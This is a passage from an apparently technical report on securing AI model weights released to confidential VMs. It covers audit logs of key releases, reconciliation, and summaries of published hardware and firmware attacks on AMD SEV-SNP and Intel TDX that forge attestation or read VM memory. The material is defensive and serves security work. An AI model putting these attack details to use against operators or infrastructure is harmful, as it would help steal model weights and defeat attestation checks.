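| Copying by code inside the VM | A flaw or backdoor in the approved image | Only the lawful release |
| Reuse of a released key | A copy of the data key and of the ciphertext | Only the lawful release |
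| Plaintext copy made elsewhere | Access to a backup, a test machine or the training cluster | Nothing |

A forged identity does not contain the data key, so an attacker who imitates server 117 perfectly must still request the key from the broker, which records the request. However, that entry may look legitimate. A partner that wanted to steal the weights could take server 117 out of service, report a repair, and request the key in that server's name from another machine. The request would then look like a plausible restart in the record.

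A developer that reads only the broker's log would miss direct use of the wrapping key. Each release requires the HSM to decrypt *E*, the encrypted data key, so the HSM's log should contain exactly one such decryption per release. An extra decryption means that somebody obtained the data key without going through the broker. Comparing the two logs takes little effort, and it works best if different people administer the two systems.

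If an attacker reads a VM's memory after a lawful release, every field in the log entry is still correct, because the right server did start the right image and receive the key. The theft happens later and involves no request to the broker, so even a perfect log would not record it. The same is true if an intruder copies the data key from a running VM and decrypts the partner's stored ciphertext on another machine.

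Code inside the VM might leave traces elsewhere. Moving a terabyte at 200 megabits per second takes about 11 hours, and network logs could show the traffic. But these logs belong to the partner, so they help against an outside intruder but not much against the partner itself.

*PS-UIE* (2026) describes a design for confidential VMs in which a monitor records events inside the machine, such as the execution of a program or a change of policy. The monitor runs in a privileged layer of the VM, where the VM's own operating system cannot alter it. It also adds a hash of each record to a register in the virtual TPM, which exposes later changes to the exported log. The monitor could detect an intruder who starts a new program to copy the weights, but it would probably miss one who misuses the approved inference server while it is running, because no new program starts.

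The release record also does not cover plaintext copies that engineers made for testing, evaluation or backup, so the developer needs a separate inventory of them.

### Matching releases with boots

Someone who only reads through the record would miss most stolen identities, because each entry looks normal. The developer can detect them by comparing the entries with what should have happened, which accountants call reconciliation.

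Suppose in October the partner restarts all 200 VMs to install an update, restarts 21 after crashes or maintenance, and boots VMs nine more times to test repaired servers. The developer therefore expects 230 key releases, but the record contains 231.

Comparing totals is not enough, because one missing release and one unexplained release would cancel out and still leave a total of 230. The developer should pair each release with one boot of the same server within a few minutes of it, then compare both with the hardware inventory and the work orders. In this case, 230 releases match a boot and one does not. The unmatched release is entry 4,817, when server 117 received the data key on 14 October at 03:12, and nobody has a record of a corresponding boot.

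There are at least three explanations. The VM may have requested the key twice during one boot because the first reply was lost, the partner's boot log may be incomplete, or another machine may have used server 117's identity. To check the first, the developer would look for another release to the same server shortly before. The developer can use the leases to tell the other two apart. Each VM takes up a whole server, so two of them cannot run on server 117 at once. If the VM that started there on 2 October renewed its lease at 09:00 on 14 October, it was running before and after the unexplained release, so another machine must have received the key.

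Not every discrepancy is worth the same effort:

| Discrepancy | Likely innocent cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Two releases to one server within minutes | Lost reply and retry | Check that both belong to the same boot |
| Release without a boot | Gap in the partner's log | Investigate at once |
| Release while an earlier VM on the same server is still renewing its lease | None likely | Treat as a stolen identity |
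| Release to a server that the inventory lists as sold or scrapped | Outdated inventory | Locate the server |
| VM answers requests but has no matching release | Sealed copy of the key, if the developer allows one | Find out where the key came from |
| Missing entry number | Software fault | Treat as possible deletion |
| Refused requests | Old image, expired certificate | Investigate if they repeat or involve an unknown image |

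Automated tools already look for some of these patterns. Prowler, a cloud security tool, has a check called *kms_key_enclave_debug_attestation_detected* that searches 90 days of AWS logs for key requests from enclaves in debug mode. These enclaves are easy to recognise because their software measurements are all zeros. Prowler treats a debug enclave that makes such a request as no better than no enclave at all.

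If the partner supplies the boot log for this comparison, a dishonest partner can invent a boot for server 117 and the totals will agree. The developer should give more weight to evidence the partner cannot easily fake, such as the developer's own work orders, signed messages from VMs that have loaded the weights, and lease renewals. A restart that nobody ordered, on a server that then served no requests, would be suspicious even if it appeared in the partner's log.

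A customer's own records can reveal an intrusion before the provider notices it. This happened in 2023, when a hacking group that Microsoft links to China read the email of 22 organisations. According to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 MEO Intrusion* (2024), the group used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login tokens. The US State Department, a Microsoft customer, detected unusual activity and notified Microsoft the next day.

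*Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*, published by ISACA, an association of IT auditors, suggests alerts for tokens that don't match the way their issuer generates tokens. This countermeasure applies directly to attestation tokens. A broker that accepts them can ask the verifier for a list of every token it has issued and compare that list with the broker's own record. A token forged with a stolen signing key would be in the broker's record but missing from the verifier's list. If the verifier's operator forged the token, however, it can add the token to the list.

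### How much a clean record should reassure

Reconciliation will sometimes find nothing after a theft and will sometimes raise a false alarm. The developer can work out what a clean result is worth with Bayes' theorem, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence. If *T* means that a theft took place, then

P(*T* | clean) = P(clean | *T*) P(*T*) / [P(clean | *T*) P(*T*) + P(clean | no *T*) P(no *T*)].

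The following numbers are invented, only to illustrate the calculation. Before looking at the record, the developer puts the chance of a theft at 5%. Without a theft, reconciliation is clean 95% of the time and leaves a harmless discrepancy unexplained the other 5%. After a theft that leaves an entry, it is clean 30% of the time, when the thief has disguised the entry well. After a theft that leaves no entry, it is clean 95% of the time, the same as without a theft.

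It is easier to follow with whole numbers. Imagine 20,000 deployments like this one, with 1,000 thefts among them. Half of the thefts leave an entry and half do not:

| | Deployments | Clean record | Unexplained discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 19,000 | 18,050 | 950 |
| Theft that leaves an entry | 500 | 150 | 350 |
| Theft that leaves none | 500 | 475 | 25 |

Of the 18,675 deployments with a clean record, 625 (about 3.3%) have suffered a theft, down from 5%. If all 1,000 thefts left an entry, 300 of them would still have a clean record, and the rate would be 300 out of 18,350, or about 1.6%. If none left an entry, the developer would have learned nothing, because the rate would stay at 5%.

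The mix of thefts therefore matters more than the quality of the log. Suppose the developer improves reconciliation until it catches every theft that leaves an entry. The 150 disguised thefts disappear from the clean column, but the 475 others stay, and the probability falls only from 3.3% to about 2.6%. To lower it much further, the developer has to make the untraced thefts less likely, for instance with better hardware protection or fewer plaintext copies.

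A discrepancy is much stronger evidence than a clean record. It appears in 1,325 of the 20,000 deployments, and 375 of those have suffered a theft, so finding one raises the probability of theft from 5% to about 28%. Most discrepancies would still be harmless, but at those odds it would be reckless to dismiss entry 4,817 as a logging error without checking.

The 30% figure is optimistic if the partner is the suspected thief and also supplies the boot records. If the partner could then produce a clean result 80% of the time, a clean record would lower the probability only to about 4.6%. Twelve clean months are also weaker evidence than twelve independent checks, because a theft that left no entry in January will not produce one in February.

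### Keeping evidence that someone can check later

The record may matter most years after it is made, when stolen weights turn up or a researcher discloses a flaw in the processors, although the calculation above assumes that the developer reads it only once. In the 2023 email case, Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the group had obtained Microsoft's signing key, but CSRB concluded that the company still did not know. Microsoft suspected a link to a break-in two years earlier but had no specific evidence of that link. Because Microsoft usually kept logs for 30 days, it was also unclear when the attack on the mailboxes had begun.

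For model weights, 30 days would be far too short. The developer should keep the record for at least as long as the weights are worth stealing, and preferably for some years longer. Microsoft warns in its guidance on investigating Azure's key store that without logs it is difficult to confirm whether anyone has accessed the material, so the customer may have to treat it as compromised. Storage is not an obstacle, because 230 releases a month, at an assumed megabyte of evidence each, come to less than 3 gigabytes a year.

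#### Raw evidence and old verdicts

The developer should keep the raw quote and the GPU reports along with any attestation token. A token records the verifier's results, and if the verifier is later found to have had a bug, nobody can tell from the token which results were wrong. Red Hat's *Keylime's durable attestation makes security auditable* (2023) describes how this could work in Keylime, an open-source attestation system for servers with TPM chips. Keylime normally discards the evidence as soon as it has a result. A new mode, experimental at the time, keeps the evidence so that an auditor can repeat the check later and get the same result.

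To repeat the check, the auditor also needs the policy and reference values that applied that day. Red Hat requires that nobody alter these afterwards, including the people who wrote them, and proposes storing their signatures in a public tamper-resistant ledger. For entry 4,817, the developer would therefore keep the text of policy 31 as well as its number.

Red Hat argues that the evidence itself needs no such protection, because the TPM has signed it, so nobody can alter it undetected, and each signed statement contains a nonce and a timer value that would expose a repeated copy. That is not enough for a record of key releases. A signature does not prevent somebody from deleting an entry, and an attacker who extracts a signing key in 2027 could use it to forge evidence dated 2026. A log that fixes each entry at the time of release guards against both.

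The software that checks the evidence can also get lost or change. In *TrustMee*, Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) propose that each machine supply or point to a small program that can check the machine's evidence. The verifier runs the program in a sandbox, which limits what it can do, and includes the program's hash in the signed result. They designed this so that verifiers could support new kinds of hardware without new code of their own. It would also let an auditor run the same program years later. If the program proved faulty, the auditor could use the hash to find every result that depended on it.

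#### Protecting the log

The developer can keep its record as an append-only log of the kind that Apple uses. If *e*ᵢ is the *i*th entry, the broker extends a hash chain by calculating

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ).

The broker should write the entry before it sends the key. If it crashes between the two steps, the record lists a release that never happened, which reconciliation will find. If it sent the key first, a crash could leave a release with no entry.

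*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) strictly enforces this order in a system for protecting users' data. Software running in a confidential VM may send user data out only after a separate ledger has confirmed an entry with the exact contents and the recipient. On a benchmark of tasks with frequent outside requests, the extra step added 0.44% to the time per task. Key releases happen far less often, so the delay should be negligible for them.

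Shiina and colleagues also describe two attacks that a hash chain alone does not stop. In a split view, the operator keeps two logs and shows them to different readers. In a rollback, the operator presents an older, valid version of the log that lacks the latest entries. To counter these attacks, they run the ledger in a TEE and identify it by a public key that it generates itself. The ledger holds the key to users' stored conversations and releases it only to approved software that is bound to the same ledger. Without that binding, two ledgers could both pass attestation, and a user could not tell which one contained the entries.

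A developer could use the same idea for weights by splitting the data key and giving one part to the ledger. The ledger would release its part only after recording the request, so nobody could obtain the whole key from the two services without leaving an entry. However, Shiina and colleagues assume that a provider avoids anything its users could detect, and this deterrent is weaker for weights.

Another defence is to have outsiders, called witnesses, check that no existing log entries have been changed or removed, and countersign the log's latest hash. *Hardening Witnesses with Confidential Computing*, from transparency.dev, warns that witnesses keep no history of what they have signed, so misuse of a witness's key is harder to detect than misuse of the log's own key. The developer and its auditor should therefore each save the countersigned hashes.

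Witnesses are useful even when the developer keeps the log itself, because a government, an insurer or the partner may later ask whether the developer has concealed a loss, and a log that only the developer controls cannot settle that question. The same problem arises in NVIDIA's reference architecture, which makes one party, the key-release authority, responsible for both the reference values and the audit of releases. A dishonest administrator could approve a bad machine and alter the record to hide it, unless someone else receives a copy of the record as it is written.

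Standards for such logs are still incomplete, so for now each developer has to design its own. The IETF draft *SCITT Architecture* (2023) describes a general register of signed statements that issuers can add to but not delete from, and that auditors can access. IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats)* lists current drafts from November 2026 on a common format for attestation results and on markers that show how recent evidence is. Neither prescribes what a record of key releases should contain, and a later version of *RATS and Behavioral Evidence* notes that the proposal defines no cryptographic link between an attestation result and a particular log entry.

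#### Firmware status on the day of release

The release policy for the 200 VMs requires Intel's firmware to be up to date, but whether it counts as up to date depends on which edition of Intel's data the verifier uses. Intel publishes a list of security levels for each type of processor, with the newest level first. Under Intel's documented procedure, the verifier goes down the list and compares version numbers until it reaches a level that the machine fully meets. The machine is then given that level's status, such as "UpToDate" or "OutOfDate".

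When Intel discloses flaws, it publishes a new edition of the list, usually on the same day, for verifiers that request "early" data. By default, verifiers get the "standard" data, which is updated 12 months later. Intel introduced the delay to give its customers more choice. According to *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation*, Intel disclosed several flaws in TDX on 10 February 2026, and the standard data will reflect them from 10 February 2027.

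In October 2026, two honest verifiers could therefore disagree about server 117. Suppose it has a fourth-generation Xeon processor and version 1.5.16 of the TDX module, which was recent enough to fix the flaws disclosed in August 2025. Fixing the February 2026 flaws requires version 1.5.24. If all other firmware is current, a verifier using the default data should rate the server as up to date, while one using the early data should rate it as out of date. An entry that contains only "up to date" doesn't show which data the verifier used.

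Each edition has a number, which the developer should add to every entry. *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, a forum post by the Intel moderator Scott_R_Intel, explains that verifiers can also request editions between "standard" and "early" by number. Intel's server returns the error "410 Gone" for any edition older than the standard one. The edition for the May 2025 disclosures should already be unavailable, because the default moved to a later edition in August 2026. An auditor who wants to reproduce an old verdict will need the developer's copy of the edition, along with the revocation lists and NVIDIA's manifests from the same day.

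#### Looking again after a disclosure

One of the main reasons to keep old quotes is that they can be checked again when revocation lists change. In 2025, researchers extracted a genuine Intel attestation key and built a program that used it to fake quotes. Intel updated its revocation lists in November in response, and said that the program's quotes should now fail. A sample tool that came with the program still accepted them because it used an older, stored copy of the list. A developer that has kept its quotes would check all of them against both lists. If a quote passes with the old list and fails with the new one, the key was released to a machine whose certificate Intel has since revoked.

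If a flaw were found in firmware, the developer would search the record by firmware version. After the February 2026 disclosure, it could list every key release to a server with a TDX module older than the fixed version, and find the first and last dates on which each server was exposed. Red Hat suggests this kind of query for Keylime, as well as checking how many machines would have passed a stricter policy. Exposure starts with the first release to a vulnerable server, even if that was before the disclosure, because an attacker may already have known about the flaw.

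Such a search needs the raw version numbers. Intel's library for checking quotes can return a list of the security advisories that apply to a machine, but Intel reports that for a time this list omitted some advisories about the TDX module, although the status and date were correct. A developer that had stored only the library's output and searched it for an advisory's number might have concluded that an affected server was safe.

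The problem extends beyond one company's defaults. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, notes that in 2022 researchers found vulnerable Intel SGX platforms that still had a trusted status months after disclosure. A developer that repeats the check only when the official status changes may do so a year late. It should repeat the check on the day of each disclosure, using the early data.

If the search finds that 60 of the 200 servers ran the flawed module while they held the weights, the developer can work out which model versions were exposed and for how long, and can refuse to release more keys to those servers until the partner has updated them. It should also raise its estimate of how likely an untraced theft is, even though the record has not changed.

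## Software attacks by whoever controls the host

An intruder who has taken over a server's hypervisor, or a partner that owns the server, can attack a confidential VM without opening the case. Researchers published several such attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP in 2026. Azure's confidential H100 machines and the servers on which NVIDIA validated its reference architecture both use SEV-SNP. Some of the attacks let a modified image pass as the approved one, so the key broker sends the data key to the wrong software. Others read or take over the VM after the broker has correctly released the key, without interfering with attestation.

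None of these attacks breaks the GPU, which holds the weights most of the time. But the weights pass through the VM first, and Gu and colleagues point out that anyone who compromises the VM also undermines the GPU's protection.

### Fabricked

AMD server processors consist of several smaller chips connected by an internal network called Infinity Fabric. Part of this network routes each memory request to either main memory or a device. The AMD Secure Processor sets the routing rules for main memory. The server's boot firmware sets the rules for devices and should then request that the Secure Processor lock them. SEV-SNP treats the boot firmware as untrusted, and a malicious version may omit this request.

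Schlüter, Wech and Shinde found in *FABRICKED* (2026) that the Secure Processor did not check for the lock, and that its own requests for main memory followed the device rules whenever the two sets of rules overlapped. A partner with modified boot firmware could therefore divert data that the Secure Processor was writing to memory.

The diverted data belongs to the reverse map table, which records who owns each 4-kilobyte page of memory and stops the hypervisor from writing to a VM's pages. If the data never arrives, the table keeps whatever the hypervisor put there, and SEV-SNP still starts without an error. The attacker can then alter the page where the Secure Processor keeps a VM's settings and launch measurement. That page is encrypted, but only the table protects it against changes.

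Schlüter and colleagues demonstrated two uses of this on an EPYC 9135, an AMD Zen 5 processor. First, they gave a modified VM the measurement of an approved one, and the Secure Processor signed it every time. Second, they turned on debug mode in a VM that had already passed attestation, which let the hypervisor request the VM's memory decrypted. An attacker can scramble the encrypted setting but can't choose the result, so each attempt has a 50% chance of success. Over 1,006 trials, the attack averaged 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds, and the VM could not detect it.

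If the partner forged a measurement, the developer's record would contain an entry for a listed chip, with a genuine signature and the approved measurement. The entry would also match a boot if the partner forged the measurement during a routine restart. Only the firmware version would suggest a problem. The debug attack would add no entry to the record.

Fabricked is more practical for a dishonest partner than for a remote intruder, because the attacker has to control the boot firmware as well as the hypervisor. Some motherboards accept only firmware signed by their manufacturer, which would hinder an intruder. But cloud providers often have custom motherboards, so they can approve their own firmware.

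AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists fixes for three generations of server processors, although Schlüter and colleagues could test only the newest. AMD rates the flaw 5.9 out of 10 for severity, counting only damage to integrity. That rating is too low for a developer with valuable weights, because the debug attack reads the VM's memory.

### BreakFAST

Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, in *BREAKFAST* (2026), achieved the same two results with control of the hypervisor alone. They used a confused-deputy attack, in which a less privileged component gets a more privileged one to act for it. The hypervisor can have the Secure Processor carry out routine operations on a VM's memory. It can also change the addresses of certain components on the chip. If it makes a component's addresses overlap with those of that memory, the Secure Processor writes to the component instead.

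In this way, Giersfeld and colleagues reached the network that controls the whole processor's settings. They switched off the check that keeps devices out of the VMs' protected memory, then used an ordinary graphics card to alter the page that holds the VM's settings and measurement. The attack worked on Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors. It turned on debug mode in all 100,000 trials, taking 3.2 milliseconds on average, and also forged a measurement successfully every time.

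The attacker pauses the VM, reads what it wants, restores the original settings and lets the VM continue. A later attestation report would look normal, and the key release record would contain only the earlier lawful release. The only sign might be an unexplained pause, but such pauses also occur in ordinary operation.

Copying a terabyte of weights through the debug interface would probably require a long and noticeable pause, so the 32-byte data key is the more attractive target. This is another reason for the approved software to erase the key after loading the weights. But debug mode also allows writing, so a determined attacker could still change the software in the VM and have it copy the weights back from the GPU.

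BreakFAST is the more worrying of the two attacks for most developers, because an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor already has everything needed to carry it out. AMD (2026) rates the severity of the worse of the two underlying flaws at 8.5 and warns that it could let an attacker run code on the Secure Processor. AMD has released fixes for both.

### Attacks on a running VM

Simultaneous multithreading lets one processor core run two programs at once, as if it were two cores. If a VM uses one half of a core, the hypervisor may be using the other. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) found an undocumented setting, shared by the two halves, that lets the hypervisor shift the VM's stack pointer. The stack pointer marks where a program keeps its temporary values and the addresses it should return to, so shifting it can make the program use the wrong data or jump to the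 wrong code.

StackWarp affects Zen 1 to Zen 5. Zhang and colleagues used it to recover an RSA private key, log in over SSH without the right password, and gain administrator rights in two ways. An administrator inside the VM can copy the weights, even though the attack doesn't read memory directly. The developer's record would again contain only the lawful release.

An image without SSH or the *sudo* command would block two of the four demonstrations, but not the second route to administrator rights, which attacks the Linux kernel. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* rates the flaw at only 3.2 or 4.6, depending on the scale, and AMD has released mitigations. A developer can also avoid the problem by refusing VMs that run with multithreading. The launch policy in AMD's attestation report includes this setting, so the broker can check it. Running without multithreading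 reduces processor performance somewhat, which matters less when the GPU does most of the computation.

Another attack works even on a processor without a known flaw. The host gives each VM a set of tables that describe its virtual hardware, and these can contain small programs that the VM's kernel runs. Shen and Qin cite BadAML, a 2025 attack by Takekoshi and colleagues, in which a malicious host uses the tables to insert its own code into the kernel. The launch measurement does not cover the tables, so the compromised VM could still produce a genuine report with the correct measurement and up-to-date firmware. The developer has to close this gap in the VM image. Shen and Qin recommend using SEV-SNP's privilege levels to isolate parts of the VM from each other.

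Schlüter and colleagues cite an attack called HyperTheft that recovers neural-network weights. It works because SEV-SNP encrypts the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, so a hypervisor can see when values repeat. AMD has since added a feature to newer chips that hides the ciphertext. The danger is probably smaller for the 200 VMs, because their GPUs do the calculations and the weights pass through the VM's memory only while loading.

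### The root seed on EPYC Milan

Firmware updates can fix Fabricked, BreakFAST and StackWarp, but not Shen and Qin's attack on EPYC Milan, the Zen 3 generation that introduced SEV-SNP. To carry it out, an attacker must control the host and rewrite its firmware, which an administrator can do remotely through the server's management controller.

The first step, MilanLaunchy, runs the attacker's code on the Secure Processor. It uses a flaw that AMD mentioned in 2021 without giving details. The flaw is in start-up code permanently built into the chip, and Milan allows old firmware to be installed, so the attack remains possible on every Milan processor. AMD responded by raising the security version of later firmware. An attacker running the old firmware could then obtain only the old version's signing key, and Shen and Qin agree that this contained the flaw as long as the root seed stayed secret.

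The second step, BadFuse, obtains the root seed. AMD stores the seed in fuses on the chip and blocks software from reading them, but did not block software from writing to them. Shen and Qin found two independent ways to use this write access to recover the full seed. One requires a restart for each of the seed's 256 bits. That many restarts would stand out in a boot log, but the partner keeps that log.

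A rule that requires the latest firmware then stops working, because an attacker who has the seed can start at the top of the hash chain and calculate the signing key for any version. If the developer accepts only version 29 or later, the attacker can sign with the version 29 key, and the signature will match AMD's certificate for that chip at that version. Raising the minimum to 30 does not help, and Shen and Qin note that an attacker can even sign for versions AMD has not released.

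Any computer with the seed, not just a server, can sign a forged report that contains the approved measurement, the identifier of a listed chip and a public key chosen by the attacker. The broker would send the data key to the attacker and record a normal release. Comparing the record with boots and lease renewals might still expose the forgery. A search by firmware version would not, because the attacker chose the version.

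A list of approved chips limits the damage, since the attacker must extract the seed from a listed chip. The list gives little protection against the partner, who runs all the listed chips. Switching to the VLEK, the key without a chip identifier, would not help either, because AMD relies on the VCEK to deliver the VLEK to the chip.

Shen and Qin reported MilanLaunchy on 6 January 2026, and AMD asked them to keep it secret until 12 May. They reported BadFuse on 8 April. AMD answered three weeks later that no action was necessary, because the attack first requires MilanLaunchy, which uses a flaw already disclosed. That is a poor reason, because AMD designed the VCEK so that a break-in on old firmware would not endanger reports from new firmware, and BadFuse defeats this protection. Shen and Qin have published their code.

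A developer should therefore exclude Milan from any release policy for valuable weights. Azure's confidential H100 machines probably use the next generation, Genoa, as did the H100 server that Gu and colleagues tested. The developer can confirm this from AMD's certificate for each chip, which names the product line.

An additional check on decrypted firmware stops MilanLaunchy on Zen 4 and Zen 5, but Shen and Qin tested BadFuse only on Milan. AMD says BreakFAST might allow an attacker to run code on the Secure Processor of newer chips, so it is important to know whether those chips protect their fuses against writing better than Milan does.

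### Intel TDX

Published attacks on TDX have mostly been less direct. Several use single-stepping, in which the host interrupts a VM after almost every instruction to observe what it is doing. Gu and colleagues cite *TDXdown* (2024) and *TDXploit* (2025), which both do this, and *TELESCOPE* (2026), which uses performance counters on a neighbouring core to leak data. In another 2026 attack, TDXRay, researchers reconstructed users' prompts to a language model word for word by watching which parts of the processor's cache the software used while it split the prompts into tokens.

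These methods reveal which instructions a program runs and which addresses it uses. This can expose prompts, because different words cause different accesses. Weights are harder to steal this way because the software loads them in much the same order whatever their values. The data key and the VM's private key are more realistic targets if the encryption software behaves differently depending on the key. Good cryptographic libraries avoid this. These attacks don't forge a quote and would leave no trace in the release record.

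TDX has also had more direct flaws, such as those Intel disclosed in the TDX module, and a developer can guard against them by requiring a minimum module version.

The shorter list of attacks on TDX is weak evidence that it is safer. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to study Intel's protection against malicious boot firmware but gave up because the mechanism is proprietary and undocumented. AMD has published the source code of some of its firmware, which helped the researchers find Fabricked. They also cite a review of TDX in which Google's reviewers considered malicious boot firmware and found no weakness, but complained about missing specifications and source code. Intel now publishes the TDX module's code, but its boot-time platform checks are separate and remain closed.

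The *BreakFAST* project page (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) leaves open whether a similar attack would work on Intel. The paper mentions earlier research on an undocumented instruction that gives privileged access to the internal networks of several Intel processors. In March 2026, Ermolov extracted a root key for Intel's older SGX technology from Gemini Lake, a low-power chip that does not support TDX. A developer choosing between AMD and Intel should therefore regard TDX as less thoroughly examined, though no equivalent of the attack on Milan has been published for it.

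### Leaks between the VM and the GPU

The host can also observe the traffic between a VM and its GPU. Gu and colleagues examined six kinds of traffic on an H100 and found weaknesses in most of them:

- The driver encrypts the content of its commands to the GPU's control processor, but the headers and queue positions are readable. The host can see when a command starts and finishes, and might be able to skip, repeat or reorder commands.
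- The time taken by a transfer through the control processor partly reveals its size. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, while those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer.
- When the driver erases GPU memory, it signs the commands but does not encrypt them. The signal that erasure has finished has no protection, so the host could tamper with it.
- The host can still read non-zero values from 1,042 register fields.

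All this reveals very little about the weights. The 1,042 fields hold 4 bytes each, about 4 kilobytes in total. Even if every field contained new weight data at each reading, the host would have to read them all about 240 million times to collect a terabyte. The GPU's firewall also blocks the host from the memory that holds the weights. The command headers and timings show when the GPU is busy and what kind of work it might be doing. The partner already knows the model's approximate size because it stores the ciphertext.

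The possible changes to commands deserve more attention than the leaks, because a host that can influence what the GPU does might be able to expose data. Gu and colleagues found that some command queues in shared memory were unprotected, which could let an attacker point the GPU to malicious commands. They think the GPU's signature check may still block those commands.

A larger uncertainty is how the traffic that carries the weights is protected. Gu and colleagues could not confirm this because NVIDIA's CUDA software, which handles the traffic, is closed source. They reasoned that the weights must be encrypted with a session key, because the design would make no sense otherwise. A developer could check this on its own test server by loading dummy weights with a recognisable pattern and searching the shared memory for that pattern. The test should use the same number of GPUs as the real deployment,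 since Gu and colleagues could test only one GPU per VM.

The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the remaining metadata and making transfer times less informative. Before deployment, the developer should ask NVIDIA which of these changes it has made. The release record would not help detect any of these leaks, because they occur after the key is released.

### Patches and minimum versions

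Requiring a minimum firmware version defends against Fabricked and BreakFAST. An attacker can use them to forge a VM's measurement but not the firmware version, so the broker can refuse reports from vulnerable firmware.

AMD released the fixes for both attacks in the same firmware packages. The table shows when it sent them to server manufacturers, how long that was after the researchers' reports, and the minimum version that AMD recommends against Fabricked:

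| Processor | Fix released | Days after Fabricked report | Days after BreakFAST report | Minimum SEV-SNP firmware version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPYC 9005 (Zen 5, Turin) | 26 November 2025 | 115 | 61 | 5 |
| EPYC 9004 (Zen 4, Genoa) | 15 December 2025 | 134 | 80 | 28 |
| EPYC 7003 (Zen 3, Milan) | 2 December 2025 | 121 | 67 | 29, plus a separate mitigation flag |

The partner then had to install the update, which takes more time. The minimum for Milan helps only if nobody has extracted the chip's root seed.

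On 24 September 2026, AMD removed the minimum versions and mitigation flags for BreakFAST from its bulletin without giving a reason, so a developer no longer has an official number to check. The version numbers for Fabricked are still a sensible requirement because the two fixes arrived together, but they may not prove that a server has the BreakFAST fix. According to Shen and Qin, the host can load new SEV-SNP firmware on a running machine, so the version number could rise without the rest of the package being updated. The developer should ask the partner for a written statement of the full package version on each server, although a dishonest partner could lie.

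#### The months before disclosure

AMD published the Fabricked bulletin on 14 April 2026 and the BreakFAST bulletin on 12 May. For the 282 days between the first report, on 3 August 2025, and the second bulletin, AMD knew of at least one unpublished attack of this kind. If the 200 VMs had run on AMD servers and the partner had restarted them at the usual rate of 230 key releases a month, the broker would have released keys about 1,900 times between the Fabricked report and the public bulletin. Until the partner installed the fix, the attestation report behind any of those releases could have been false, and the developer would have had no reason to suspect it.

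The partner may have known earlier. Schlüter and colleagues describe this as a basic difficulty of disclosure in confidential computing. Cloud providers must learn of a flaw before their customers so that they can install the fix, but they are also the potential attackers. Schlüter and colleagues told only AMD, which took responsibility for informing others.

A developer can shorten this period by raising the minimum firmware version after each release instead of waiting for a bulletin. For example, its contract could give the partner 30 days to install new firmware, after which the broker would refuse older versions. By 26 December 2025, nearly four months before the bulletin, this rule would have excluded the firmware vulnerable to Fabricked on Turin servers. However, a server that missed the deadline could not restart its VM, and the partner would have less time to find faults in an update.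 The rule still seems worthwhile for valuable weights, though it would not help during the two to four months before a fix exists.

The minimum would have to rise often. In 2025, Google found a way to load malicious microcode (the processor's lowest-level software), and AMD issued a fix that a VM can confirm through its attestation report after a firmware update and a restart. *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020*, a notice from the server manufacturer Thomas-Krenn, describes a flaw disclosed in October 2025 that affected Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 and let an administrator write to the reverse map table during start-up. AMD (2026) listed further SEV-SNP flaws in February, followed by Fabricked in April and BreakFAST in May. Given this record, a developer should assume that somebody already knows of a flaw that has not yet been disclosed.

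When a bulletin appears, searching the record by firmware version reliably lists the model versions that Fabricked may have exposed, because the attacker could not disguise the firmware version. The list does not show whether anyone used the flaw.

A higher minimum affects a running VM only when it restarts or renews its lease, so the developer should have the partner relaunch every VM after an update.

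## Physical attacks and the location of the chip

Firmware updates do not stop an attacker who can open a server and put a device between the processor and its memory. Researchers published three such attacks in 2025. One of them, TEE.fail, works on servers with up-to-date firmware and recovers an Intel key that the attacker can use to sign false attestation quotes. The developer therefore needs to know who has physical access to the chips that receive its data key. Attestation helps only partly, because a report identifies the chip but not the building it is in.

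### Patterns in encrypted memory

A server's memory modules plug into slots on the motherboard. With TDX and SEV-SNP, the processor encrypts a confidential VM's data before sending it to these modules. An interposer is a small circuit board that an attacker fits between a module and its slot. Some interposers only record the traffic, and others can redirect it.

Intel's server processors encrypt memory in 16-byte blocks with a method called AES-XTS. If *P* is the content of a block, *a* its address and *k* the memory key, the ciphertext is

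*C* = Enc(*k*, *a*, *P*).

The formula contains no counter or random number, so the same content at the same address always encrypts to the same ciphertext. Cryptographers call this deterministic encryption. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it a major root cause of the 2025 attacks and notes that current TEEs generally encrypt memory this way.

An observer on the memory connection never learns the encryption key *k*, but can see when a value repeats at the same address and gradually build a dictionary for each address. Intel's (2025) technical paper on memory protection describes this encryption method as a codebook. The encryption works best when an attacker sees the ciphertext only once, for example after removing the memory modules from a server that has just lost power.

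How much a dictionary reveals depends on how many values a block might hold. Weights are a poor target because a block could contain eight 16-bit numbers, which allows far too many combinations to list, and the software normally loads each block only once. Software that uses a secret key is much more vulnerable. To sign a message quickly, it may split a secret number into short pieces and use each piece to pick an entry from a table. If the pieces are 4 bits long, the table has 16 entries, and an observer who recognises the chosen entry by its ciphertext learns 4 bits of the secret. After 64 such observations, the observer has a complete 256-bit number.

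Good cryptographic libraries take the same time and access the same memory addresses whatever the secret is. This protects against an observer who measures time or watches addresses, but the values in memory and their ciphertexts still vary with the secret.

Intel's older SGX technology for personal computers resisted this kind of attack because the encryption changed with every write, but it could protect only 512 megabytes. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel gave up the changing encryption when it extended the protection to a terabyte of memory on servers. Intel indicated that no microcode update can change the encryption on existing processors. Programmers can mix random values into sensitive data, but Intel warns that doing so once only makes the dictionary larger. Changing the random values at every write works better but uses more memory.

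### WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

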